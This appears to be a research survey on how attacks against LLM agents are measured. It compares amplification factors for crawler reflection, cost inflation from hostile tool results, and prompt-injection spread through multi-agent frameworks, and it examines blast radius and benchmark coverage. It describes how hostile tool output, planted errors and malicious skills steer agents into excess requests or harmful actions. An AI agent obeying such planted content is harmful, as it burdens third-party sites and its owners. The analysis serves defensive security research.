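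Browsing agents seem much harder to find in uninvited traffic. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot (2026)* describes websites left open to the public from January to May 2026 that attracted crawlers and security scanners, but no visitors that clearly matched the browsing agents under study. This is weak evidence about agents on popular sites, since users had no particular reason to send an agent to these.

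Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, examined four weeks of traffic to Glasp, an established site with summaries of YouTube videos. ChatGPT's fetcher requested tens of thousands of its pages, 57.8% of which neither Google's nor Bing's main crawler had visited in the preceding four weeks. Rarely visited pages can take more resources to serve because a site is less likely to have a copy ready. Chen and colleagues mention that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, attributed about 35% of its page views but more than 65% of its most resource-intensive requests to bots.

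Unlike this other traffic, deliberate reflection is triggered by someone who wants to burden the site and has no use for the pages. A victim with no connection to the task would receive no requests in a benign run, so an amplification factor can't be calculated against that baseline without dividing by zero. The sensible measure is the number of requests per attacker message or planted page, reported with their rate and size.

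### What the victim can observe

A site's logs show each request's time, page, source address and self-reported program name, but these details don't identify the person who triggered the request. A high rate might reflect popularity, as in Fastly's data, and simultaneous requests for the same page are normal for xAI's fetcher. According to Flesch, a victim of the ChatGPT flaw would have seen requests under the crawler's own name from about 20 addresses at once. Only OpenAI could have connected those requests to the message that triggered them.

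The flaw was easy to trace to one company, and OpenAI protected every potential victim at once by disabling the function. A victim of the mailbox attack would have had to contact thousands of website owners, and Jakobsson and Menczer pointed out that many of them might not have recorded who filled in the form.

Some AI services are much harder to identify than ChatGPT's crawler. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's requests came from one network and Anthropic's from two, and both companies' requests included the fetcher's name. xAI's requests were labeled as coming from ordinary browsers and came from 7,774 addresses in about 1,260 networks. In a sample of 100, 62 came from internet and phone providers, so a site that blocked those networks could also shut out human visitors. The researchers could attribute the requests only because they had put a distinctive tag in each web address,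 which a victim can't do.

A name in a request is also easy to fake, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki counted only fetches whose origin Cloudflare had verified. Cloudflare has proposed a stronger method, in which the operator cryptographically signs each request.

A site can try to recognise agent software without the operator's cooperation. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, had six web agents visit a test site 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. A classifier that used mouse movements, typing and other behaviour on the page identified every agent and human session correctly. Accuracy was between 77% and 86% when it used connection details, request headers or timing alone. Agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had such similar connection details and headers that the classifier never recognised Google's from either type of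 data.

These results probably overstate what a site could achieve in practice. All the agents followed the same instructions on a site designed to bring out their differences, and Kang and colleagues did not test later versions or agents that tried to hide. Recording behaviour also requires the visitor to run a script on the page. None of the three fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested showed signs of running scripts, so a site would lack the most informative evidence for traffic like that in the ChatGPT flaw.

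Recognising the software doesn't always reveal the operator either. Three of the six agents were open-source programs that anyone can run. A site owner who knows only that a flood comes from one of them can block it, but has nobody to ask for a fix or for the records that would lead to the attacker. A site that blocks a large assistant may also lose the visitors that the assistant sends. Fastly's *Threat Insights Report 26Q1* (2026) recommends considering a bot's intent as well as its identity, but in a reflection attack a genuine crawler can carry out the attacker's intent.

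## Spread between agents and harm done

Unlike a website flooded with requests, an agent that receives hostile content from another agent may pass it on, becoming an amplifier as well as a victim. To measure such an attack, researchers have to count the agents it reaches and estimate the harm those agents do.

### Infections per agent

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) defines an amplification factor as the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. An agent counts as compromised once a hostile message has led it into an unsafe state or put it under the attacker's control. The paper compares the factor to the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. It proposes a benchmark but contains no measurements.

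In the simplest case, the factor is the number of agents that accept messages from a compromised agent, multiplied by the probability that each fails to reject a hostile message. If four agents accept its messages and each has a 50% chance of failing, the factor is 2. The table shows the average number of newly infected agents in three generations, starting from one infected agent.

| Factor | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Total, including the first agent | Eventual total without a size limit |
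|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 4.6 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | Unlimited |

Each generation is smaller than the last if the factor is below 1 and larger if it is above 1. Below 1, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − factor), however large the network is. Factors of 0.9 and 1.1 look similar after three generations, but after 50 the totals are about 10 and 1,280. The bandwidth amplification factor has no such threshold. Servers with factors of 0.9 and 1.1 are about equally useless to an attacker, because the bytes they send don't trigger further replies.

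These are averages, so an outbreak with a factor above 1 can still die out by chance. If each agent has four listeners and a 50% chance of infecting each one, the first agent infects nobody in one case out of 16, and about 9% of outbreaks end early.

A finite network eventually stops the growth. With ten agents and a factor of 2, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 agents are infected after three rounds. The four newest would infect eight more, but only three uninfected agents are left, so their factor is at most 0.75.

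Averaged over a finished outbreak, the factor is always below 1, even if the attack took over the whole network. Every compromised agent except the first caught the infection from another agent, so an outbreak that reaches B agents contains B − 1 infections. The average number of infections per compromised agent is therefore (B − 1) ÷ B, which is 0.9 for ten agents and 0.999 for a thousand. The factor is informative only for the early generations, while nearly all agents are still uninfected.

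Even then, it can be hard to tell which agent infected which. If an agent receives messages from two compromised neighbours and each has an independent 50% chance of infecting it, its risk of infection is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If it becomes infected, both messages may have contributed.

### A planted error in small networks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a marked error spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They placed the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. After each message, they recorded the share of agents whose output repeated the error or relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the error only to reject it.

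The frameworks connect their agents in different ways. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with the other agents, and in a mesh, all agents read one shared conversation.

| Framework | Shape | Agents | Final share with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
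| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The share of agents with the error rose step by step in the chains. In the stars, it jumped as soon as the coordinator adopted the error, and in the meshes, nearly every agent had the error within three messages. Some teams included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the error.

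These percentages come from very small networks. In a team of four, 100% means three new infections. If each agent in a chain passes the error only to the next one, the amplification factor can't exceed 1, but the error can still reach the last agent. The threshold of 1 therefore matters much less in a team of four than in a network of thousands.

An error that reaches most agents in a small network would not necessarily reach most of a large one. Suppose the first LangChain agent always adopts the error and each later agent copies it from the one before with a constant probability. A final share of 89.2% then implies a probability of about 92% per step. At that rate, the error would reach on average 52% of the agents in a chain of 20, and 13% in a chain of 100. The LangChain agents in this experiment could read everything written before them, so the error might spread further in a longer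 chain than this simple calculation suggests.

In the two stars, the spread of an error depended heavily on where it entered. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the coordinator, it reached all agents in both. When they planted it in one of the workers, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One infected agent out of four would be 25%, so either the rate leaves out the first worker or that worker often failed to adopt the error. If all three LangGraph workers behave alike, the average over the four possible entry points is about 32%. That average would be misleading for the same reason as Rossow's averages over all amplifiers, since an attacker who can choose the entry point would choose the coordinator.

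The paper also gives a condition for early growth,

β × ρ > δ.

Here β is the probability that one agent's message leads a neighbour to adopt the error in a given round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly messages can circulate and build up in the network. It is n − 1 for a mesh of n agents and √(n − 1) for a star. The ratio β × ρ ÷ δ resembles the amplification factor, but it covers the whole time an agent carries the error. If agents never drop the error, δ is 0 and the ratio is infinite, so Xie and colleagues recommend comparing the two sides of the inequality instead.

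The condition is a limited guide to spread, even in Xie and colleagues' own data. A one-way chain has no loops, so ρ is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, whatever the value of β. But in a calibration test, 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain ended up repeating a meaningless codeword. The condition can also predict growth where little occurs. When the researchers switched on a filter for messages between agents, the fitted values still met the condition in all four settings they reported, although only 4% to 18% of agents ended up with the error. The fitted δ was zero in those cases, so any spread at all would have met the condition. The researchers describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

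How a false claim is presented also affects how far it spreads. In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it appeared in the team's final product. The claim rarely appeared when they stated it plainly. When they presented it more persuasively, it appeared in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI but was close to 100%, so knowing which agents communicate with each other is not enough to predict how far an attack will spread.

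### Small changes in agents, a large change in the system

Counting infected agents treats each one as either infected or not. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, measured the degree of change instead. In a pilot study, they compared normal and attacked runs of a six-agent team on the same task. The attack entered through one agent's tools. They calculated the deviation of each agent, and of the whole system, as

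‖attacked state − normal state‖ ÷ ‖normal state‖ × 100%,

where a state is a vector, or list of numbers, and the bars stand for its length. No single agent deviated by more than 3.00%, but the system deviated by 51.78%, more than 17 times as much. Shi and colleagues conclude that weak local effects accumulate as agents communicate.

Both figures are percentages from the same formula, but they are comparable only if the system's state is a suitable combination of the agents' states. The description of the pilot does not explain how the researchers combined them, and the obvious methods can't easily produce 51.78%. If they joined the six vectors end to end, the system's deviation could not exceed 3.00%. The limit would be the same if they added or averaged six vectors pointing in the same direction, and about 7% if the six were of equal length and at right angles to one another. A sum or average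 could reach 51.78% only if the vectors cancelled almost completely, leaving a sum with less than 6% of their combined length, which seems unlikely for agents working on the same task.

Six deviations of 3.00% add up to only 18%, so the system figure probably comes from a different kind of calculation. It may accumulate changes over several rounds, or come from a neural network that responds disproportionately to small changes in its input. In either case, part of the 17-fold difference would come from the measurement method, so the difference would not be an amplification factor.

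The comparison also needs a baseline, because models choose their words partly at random and two normal runs of the same task would differ. The distance between two vectors is a poor measure of harm, since changing "approve" to "reject" could move a vector less than a harmless rewording of a whole page.

The main experiments in the same paper use a measure that is easier to interpret. With eight agents and three attack instances, Shi and colleagues counted a tool attack as successful if an agent other than the attackers carried out the hostile action. Without a defence, the success rate was 45% in a tree-shaped network and 59% in a chain, with stars and random networks in between. These percentages measure what agents did, and network shape affected them much less than the entry point affected the results for LangGraph and CrewAI.

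### Observed reach and possible reach

The share of agents that one attack compromises is often called its blast radius. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it for ten coding agents that belonged to different developers but all relied on a service that a malicious developer controlled. They divided the number of compromised agents by ten and repeated the test 15 times for each of three models.

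| Model | Compromised agents, average | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.47 of 10 | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.80 of 10 | 98.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 9.87 of 10 | 98.7% |

The service had ten access points, each with a different attack, and each agent used one access point. The blast radius is therefore an average over ten attacks and does not measure how far any one attack reached. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues ran the same attacks on single agents, 15 times each. The average success rates on the Python version of the project were 84.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, identical to the blast radii, as expected if the ten agents were ten separate attempts.

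Individual attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time. If the malicious developer had used the weakest attack at all ten access points, we would expect about four compromised agents, and about ten with the strongest. The published rate of 84.7% would overestimate the first number and underestimate the second.

The experiment also shows that an attack can have a large blast radius without spreading from agent to agent. The service reached nearly all the agents directly, and none of them infected another. Fu and colleagues separately tested a chain in which each compromised agent left a file that a fresh agent read. The attack survived all five handovers with each of the three models. Each agent had only one successor, so the amplification factor could not have exceeded 1. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% per handover, since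 0.55⁵ is about 5%. The researchers present the result as evidence that such spread is possible and do not estimate its probability.

The blast radius also depends on which agents are counted in the denominator. All ten agents in this test used the malicious service. If they worked for a company with 990 other agents that never used it, the company's blast radius would be below 1%. Definitions also differ. Sharma and colleagues use "blast radius" for the number of compromised agents and "compromise rate" for the share, and they include the first agent. Fu and colleagues leave out the service where the attack started. If an attack on one of four agents doesn't spread, the share is 25% with the first agent included and 0% without it.

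Others calculate reach from permissions instead of observing it. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the set of resources it can still reach, given its permissions and what remains of a fixed allowance. Whoever sets up the system gives each resource a value between 0 and 1, and every action uses up part of the allowance. An agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions it has, and whatever the agent has already used of the allowance also counts against the sub-agent. Muruaga proves that under these rules the blast radius can't grow from one delegation to the next.

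Suppose an agent has permission to read 1,000 customer files and reads 12 of them when hijacked in a test. The observed reach is 12 and the possible reach is 1,000. Rossow found a similar gap between the maximum and average amplification factors of time servers. An observed figure can become outdated when someone finds a better attack or the owner switches to another model, but the limit set by permissions stays the same. Muruaga tested such a limit by inserting the hostile tool call directly, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. Without the permission system, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the kind of task, and none succeeded with it.

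A limit derived from permissions doesn't show how likely an attack is to reach it. An agent with access to everything has the same limit whether it resists almost all attacks or none. The limit also depends on someone having recorded every permission correctly, and the proof assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the system that enforces them.

### The probability of a harmful act

Reaching many agents or files is not necessarily harmful, and one agent can do great damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default, multiplied by the share of the money lost, multiplied by the amount at risk. Their version for an agent is

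expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful act × severity × blast radius.

Severity is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by the unrecoverable share. The recoverable share is the probability of detecting the act in time multiplied by the probability of repairing the damage after detection. Blast radius here means the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the act's reach, not a share of agents.

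If an agent has a probability h of doing something harmful at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

The table uses h = 0.01.

| Steps | Probability of at least one harmful act | Average number of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 |

Doubling the number of steps, T, multiplies this probability by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is always less than 2, although Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability rises "super-linearly" when h is small. The multiplier is 1.90 for the change from 10 steps to 20 and 1.37 for the change from 100 to 200. An attack with a step amplification factor of 2 would therefore nearly double the risk in a short task but raise it by a much smaller proportion in a long one.

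The risk could more than double if h increased during the run, for example because the agent gained access to more systems. If h were 0.01 for the first ten steps and 0.03 for the next ten, the probability would rise from 9.6% after ten steps to 33.3% after twenty. An increasing h may be realistic for some attacks, but the formula assumes that h is constant.

The formula also gives only the probability of at least one harmful act, not the number of acts. A run of 200 steps is only 1.37 times as likely as a run of 100 to include at least one, but it includes twice as many on average. If each act does further damage, as with repeated payments, the average number is the better measure.

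Suppose an agent takes ten steps and a harmful act would cost $100 for each of 500 accounts. If the owner has an 80% chance of detecting the act in time and then a 75% chance of repairing the damage, the owner can expect to recover 60% of the loss, leaving $40 per account. The expected harm is 0.096 × $40 × 500, or about $1,900. With 20 steps, it is about $3,600.

Multiplying three averages in this way can seriously underestimate the risk, because an attack can affect all three factors at once. It can make a harmful act more likely, hide it from monitoring and give the agent wider access. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of the simulated sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from real systems. An evaluator can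 avoid part of the problem by estimating the factors separately for attacked and benign runs.

### Harm without a common unit

Every byte takes up the same amount of a victim's connection, whichever server sends it, so network researchers can add bytes up and divide them. Agents, however, cause different kinds of harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars or rule breaches, so they keep a separate number for each kind of harm.

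Suppose one attack costs a company $5,000 and exposes no records, while another costs nothing but exposes 200 records. The second does more harm only if exposing a record is worse than losing $25. A single total would hide this judgement. Without an exchange rate between money and records, we can only call one attack worse than another if it is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one.

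Some harm is also impossible to undo. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment, but a company can't retrieve data that a stranger has already copied. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a financial reserve can absorb the first kind of loss but not the second, which can only be prevented.

Even when harm is measured in one unit, dividing the harm under attack by the benign baseline may not give a usable ratio, because the baseline is usually zero. For example, without an attack, an agent sends no requests to an uninvolved website. The added harm, which is the difference between the two, is still well defined.

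Severity scales have no natural unit. Sharma and colleagues suggest scoring an attack's outcome from 0 to 5, adapting a scale they attribute to AgentHarm, a test set of malicious tasks. A score of 1 might be a contained policy violation and a 5 a failure of the whole system. They add that a probability might be preferable to such a score.

A scale like this ranks outcomes, but its ratios have no meaning. A 4 is worse than a 2, though not necessarily twice as bad. Relabelling the levels from 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would keep the order but change the ratio between those two outcomes from 2 to 100. The ChatGPT crawler flaw's rating of 8.6 out of 10 has the same limitation, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how much harm an attack adds per unit of the attacker's effort.

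When a composite score combines spread and harm, the ranking of systems can depend on the weights. Sharma and colleagues propose a security score that starts at 100 and subtracts weighted amounts for the compromise rate, the severity of the harm and the delay in detection, but they don't specify the weights. Suppose an attack on system A compromises 80% of its agents but does harm of level 1, while an attack on system B compromises 20% and does harm of level 5. If we multiply the harm levels by 20 to convert them to a 100-point scale, ignore detection and weight the other two equally, A scores 50 and B scores 40. With 70% of the weight on the compromise rate, A scores 38 and B scores 56, so the ranking reverses.

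Muruaga uses a weighted sum more narrowly, to decide when an action needs a person's approval. The score combines irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, each rated from 0 to 1. With equal weights, a fully irreversible action that scores 0 on the other two factors gets 0.33, while an action that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore require approval for the second action but not for the irreversible one. Changing the weights can correct this, but whoever sets them has to decide how much irreversibility matters compared with the other two factors.

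Scores based on the number of compromised agents can also miss how the agents depend on each other. Sharma and colleagues give the example of one agent that checks another's work. If an attacker compromises only the agent doing the work, the checker may catch the harmful action. Compromising the checker too only doubles the number of compromised agents, but it removes the safeguard, because the checker can then approve the harmful action.

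## Benchmarks and the comparability of factors

Unlike a composite score, an amplification factor has no weights to choose, but researchers still have to decide what to count, what to divide it by and when to stop the run. Two factors are comparable only if the researchers made these choices in the same way, and in most studies they did not.

### The published factors side by side

The table lists the choices behind the main published factors, starting with the network measure.

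| Study | Numerator | Denominator and baseline | Cap | Setting | Headline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossow | Payload bytes the victim receives | Payload bytes the attacker sends | The server's longest reply | Real servers | 556.9, average for time servers |
| ChatGPT crawler flaw | Requests the victim receives | Messages the attacker sends | None on the list of addresses | Real service | 20–5,000, estimated |
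| Zhang and colleagues, CAF | Input tokens in a session | Input tokens in its first call | Not recorded | Test tools, six model families | Up to 14,293 |
| Zhang and colleagues, equal lengths | Cost after cache discounts | Cost of a benign session with as many turns | 4 turns | Test tools, two providers | 0.88–1.31 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Output tokens for the same queries with an honest server | 16,384 tokens per reply | Simulator, one tool per task | 65.5–658 |
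| Lee and colleagues | Input plus output tokens | The same problems without the malicious tools | 1,000 turns | Coding agent, seven problems | 5.5–142.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Steps | Steps in a benign run of the same task | Not stated | Simulated tools, 60 tasks | 3.57 on average, peak of 25 |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls | Tool calls in a clean or quiet run | From 40 turns to 200 steps | Selected business tasks | 10.30, geometric mean |
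| Sharma and colleagues | Newly infected agents | Compromised agents | None | Proposal | No measurements |

Only Rossow's bandwidth amplification factor (BAF) and the crawler's factor divide by something the attacker sent. BAF therefore measures the attacker's return on effort. The token, cost and step studies and the two studies of malicious skills divide by a benign run or by the first model call, so they measure how much the victim's resource use or spending grows. The two malicious-skill studies reported average factors of roughly 5 to 10.

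The increase in an agent's token use can differ greatly from the number of tokens added per token the attacker supplies. Suppose a session would normally use 1,000 tokens, and a hostile tool returns 49,000 superfluous ones that the agent reads once. Token use rises 50-fold, but the attacker supplied 49,000 tokens to add 49,000, so the second ratio is 1. Only this second ratio is comparable to a bandwidth amplification factor (BAF), though the agent's owner has good reason to worry about the 50-fold increase.

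### What the denominator does

For N calls with an opening prompt of P tokens and results of T tokens each, dividing the total input by P gives a cost amplification factor (CAF) of

N + N(N − 1)/2 × T/P.

In the earlier ten-call example, P is 500 and T is 1,000, so the CAF is 10 + 45 × 2 = 100. If the developers cut the opening prompt to 50 tokens, the owner pays for 9% fewer input tokens (45,500 instead of 50,000), but the CAF rises to 10 + 45 × 20 = 910, about nine times as high.

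Other denominators are much less sensitive to the opening prompt. The next table assumes that the agent would have finished after three calls without the attack and that the attacker wrote all nine tool results.

| Total input divided by | 500-token opening prompt | 50-token opening prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The first call (CAF) | 100 | 910 |
| A benign run of three calls | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| A benign run of ten calls with 800-token results | 1.2 | 1.2 |
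| The 9,000 tokens the attacker supplied | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The measure in the last row is the closest to a BAF, and we can calculate it from the small document-search experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Adding 400 tokens to the first result led to 1,215 extra input tokens over the next three calls, a return of 3.0. Adding 400 tokens to each of three results led to 2,430 extra tokens for 1,200 supplied, a return of 2.0.

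These returns match the formula. The model reads text from the first result in each of the N − 1 later calls, so the return is N − 1, or 3 in a four-call session. If the text is spread evenly over the results, the average return is N/2. To match the average open DNS resolver's BAF of 28.7, a hostile first result would have to stay in the history for about 29 more calls. A return in the hundreds requires either a very long session or text that also makes the agent write much more.

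### Sessions of equal length

Zhang and colleagues also compared attacked and benign sessions with the same number of turns. They adapted three of their attacks to a workflow of four turns and four tool calls, and ran each version five times with each of two providers. Every session completed the task. The table gives the average cost relative to the benign sessions, after cache discounts, and the median CAF for the same kinds of attack in the main experiment with Mistral Large.

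| Size of the hostile results | Cost ratio, Groq | Cost ratio, Mistral | Median CAF, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.249 | 1.308 | 4,337 |
| Small at first, larger later | 0.880 | 1.004 | 2,394 |
| Growing on a fixed schedule | 1.192 | 1.235 | 269 |

The cost ratios are thousands of times smaller than some of the CAFs, and they rank the attacks differently. Attacks whose results start small had a far higher median CAF than those whose results grow steadily, but they cost less in the four-turn test. On Groq, they cost 12% less than the benign sessions. Their early results may have been shorter than the benign ones, with too few turns left for the later growth to matter. Caching could also have contributed, as could chance, since there were only five sessions per cell.

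The fixed length is an important reason for the low ratios, because it prevents an attack from adding calls. Suppose a benign session makes four calls with P = 500 and T = 1,000, for a total of 8,000 input tokens. If an attack makes each result 25% longer, the total rises to 9,500 and the ratio is 1.19. If the longer results also extend the session to 20 calls, the total is 247,500 and the ratio is 31.

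The benign sessions also retained their history. Before cache discounts, this made them cost 1.56 times as much on Groq and 1.66 times as much on Mistral as the same calls without retained history. Dividing by the cost of a benign session cancels most of this ordinary re-reading, whereas the CAF includes it. The four-turn test therefore isolates the effect of the hostile results' size, but it can't show what an attack costs when the agent decides for itself when to stop.

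### What the attack costs the attacker

An attacker may have to write the hostile text, test it, get it in front of an agent and repeat some of this work for each victim. If the preparation costs F, each victim costs the attacker v and each victim loses h, the harm per unit of effort after n victims is

n × h ÷ (F + n × v).

In network attacks, F is small because finding amplifiers takes only minutes, so the ratio is close to h ÷ v, which the BAF measures in bytes. For a planted web page, v is close to zero, so the ratio grows with the number of victims. A single figure for the attacker's return on such a page is therefore incomplete without the number of agents that read it.

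The agent studies provide only part of this information. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the results of a tool the owner has connected. They do not estimate how hard it is to gain that control, or whether anyone would have a motive to. Xu and colleagues allow their adaptive attacker 60 attempts per task but do not give a price for them. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the attacker has to get a tool past the software company's review, and the factor leaves out the subscription and the work of building the tool.

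Zheng and Chen's figures allow a rough estimate for malicious skills. With GPT-5.5, a benign run cost $2.67 on average and an attacked run $9.29. They made about twenty attack runs per task. If none of these cost more than the attack they kept, the trial runs for one skill cost at most about $186. Each attacked run costs the victim an extra $6.62, so victims' losses would exceed the cost of the trials after 29 runs. This estimate excludes the cost of the model that wrote the attacks and the work of getting anyone to install the skill, which could easily be the hardest part.

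Some papers on attacks against language model services, as opposed to agents, give information about the attacker's budget. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model generate text without end, and states that the attack has a negligible cost and works under strict rate limits. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same work and reports that five requests per minute reduced a service to 1% of its normal throughput. "Negligible" is not a measurement, but a service's operator can compare five requests per minute directly with the limit it sets for each customer.

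### Averages, maxima and selected tasks

The headline values are also different kinds of statistics. The CAF of 14,293 is the maximum from a group of 11 sessions. The median in that group was 4,337, and a quarter of the sessions had factors of about 10,000 or more. The 658 is the largest of 12 averages, each over more than 200 queries. The 3.57 is an average over all models and tasks, and the 10.30 is a geometric mean.

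The choice between median, mean and maximum matters most when results are very uneven. The attack on Llama had a median CAF of 1 and a maximum of 2,437. Its mean over the 11 sessions was at least 222, because the largest session alone contributes 2,437 ÷ 11. An attacker who reaches thousands of such agents would do damage in proportion to the mean, while an owner setting a spending limit for one session needs to know the maximum. If they looked only at the median, both could conclude that the attack does nothing.

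Rossow's separate averages for the worst tenth of amplifiers were useful because a time server with a long list of clients usually still has a long list when the attacker returns. The largest amplification factor from several agent runs is partly luck, so an attacker can't count on repeating it, but can choose the model, the task and the kind of hostile text.

An equivalent for agents would therefore average several runs of each task, then average the worst tenth of the tasks. Xu and colleagues ran 60 tasks five times each, so their worst tenth would be six tasks. Zhou and colleagues used 261 queries from one test set, so their worst tenth would be 26, though they would need repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of 5 to 11 sessions, so a worst tenth would be a single session, too few for a useful average.

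The choice of tasks also affects what the averages represent. Xu and colleagues used a sample of GAIA questions that preserved the mix of 14 categories, so their average should apply reasonably well to the whole set. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that need one tool and one exchange, and dropped those for which the agent never called the tool. Dropping those questions is sensible, because a tool can't attack an agent that doesn't use it, but the resulting factor applies only to sessions in which the agent calls the tool.

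A benign baseline can also exclude tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, three of the four models studied by Yu and colleagues failed the chosen task even without an attack, so only Claude Sonnet 5 received a factor, 4.55. Hard tasks tend to drop out of such comparisons, although an agent that is already struggling might be easy to keep working.

Most of the studies simulated their tools, and several tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. It is hard to predict how either choice affects the factors. A real service might cut off an agent that calls it repeatedly, or return errors that cause more calls. Newer models aren't consistently more resistant. In the adaptive experiment by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher factor than GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower one.

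### Different attacks on the same tasks

A fairer comparison would run several attacks on the same model and task with the same cap. Yu and colleagues did this on a small scale, with two models, two tasks and a limit of 40 turns. They compared their attack, OverServe, with versions of LoopTrap and two other published attacks, A2M and the Sponge Tool Attack. Each factor in the table is the number of tool calls under attack divided by the number in a clean run.

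| Attack | Background updates finished | Background updates ongoing |
|---|---|---|
| A2M | 1.25–1.50 | 1.17–1.25 |
| Sponge Tool Attack | 1.00–1.83 | 1.00–1.83 |
| LoopTrap | 2.00–10.00 | 2.50–10.00 |
| OverServe | 1.25–1.50 | 7.00–10.00 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on whether updates are ongoing or finished. With ongoing updates, OverServe had the highest factor in three of the four combinations of model and task, and tied with LoopTrap at 10 in the fourth because of the cap. With finished updates, LoopTrap had a higher factor than OverServe in all four. The comparison covers only two tasks, and researchers who adapt other people's attacks to their own test may not make them as effective as they could be.

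An attack can perform very differently outside the study that introduced it. OverThink, the earlier attack on reasoning models, increased reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 46, according to Iyer and colleagues. When Zhou and colleagues ran a version of it on their own queries, output tokens rose by factors of 1.5 to 34. The lowest values were for Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model and so has little reasoning to prolong. Zhou and colleagues also had to put the distracting material in the user's question because their tasks involved no retrieved documents.

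Zhang and colleagues did not attempt such a comparison with the two studies that reported factors of 658 and 142, because the original programs were not public and the settings and metrics differed too much. Nobody can establish which of these attacks is the strongest until researchers can rerun each other's attacks, or at least publish raw counts for each run.

### What the security benchmarks record

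Shared benchmarks could solve part of this problem, but the common ones do not measure cost. To check which kinds of attack six public benchmarks cover, Iyer and colleagues collected 2,521 attacks on language models from 932 papers and arranged them in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets were bypassing a model's safety training, hijacking its tools, stealing information and disrupting the service, which includes denial of wallet.

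| Benchmark | Size | What the attacks aim at |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours | Bypassing safety training |
| AdvBench | 520 harmful behaviours | Bypassing safety training |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours | Bypassing safety training |
| StrongREJECT | 17 attack methods | Bypassing safety training |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Hijacking tools, stealing information |
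| AgentDojo | 629 cases | Hijacking tools, stealing information |

The benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 combinations in the grid, and none of those involved disrupting the service. None of the benchmarks recorded a token ratio, a latency ratio or the cost of an attack. Only InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents with tools, and both measure whether the attacker's action succeeded. An agent that ignores a request to send money but uses a hundred times its usual budget would therefore get a good security score.

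A language model classified most of the attacks in this audit, with some errors, but the researchers mapped the benchmarks themselves by reading the documentation. The finding about coverage therefore depends on the choice of six benchmarks, but not on the model's judgement. Private test suites may cover more, as Iyer and colleagues point out, and some public tools already do. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, a documentation page for a security scanner, describes a test for reasoning models that compares latency and token counts. The test program that Zhang and colleagues built for their experiments also records input tokens, output tokens and tool calls for every turn.

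The gap partly reflects what researchers have studied. Jailbreaking appeared in 712 of the 932 papers and service disruption in 49. A study can also be about "amplification" without reporting an amplification factor. *Breaking Agents*, whose subtitle mentions "malfunction amplification", tests attacks that mislead agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions and reports failure rates above 80%. These rates can't exceed 100% and don't measure the resources that failed runs use.

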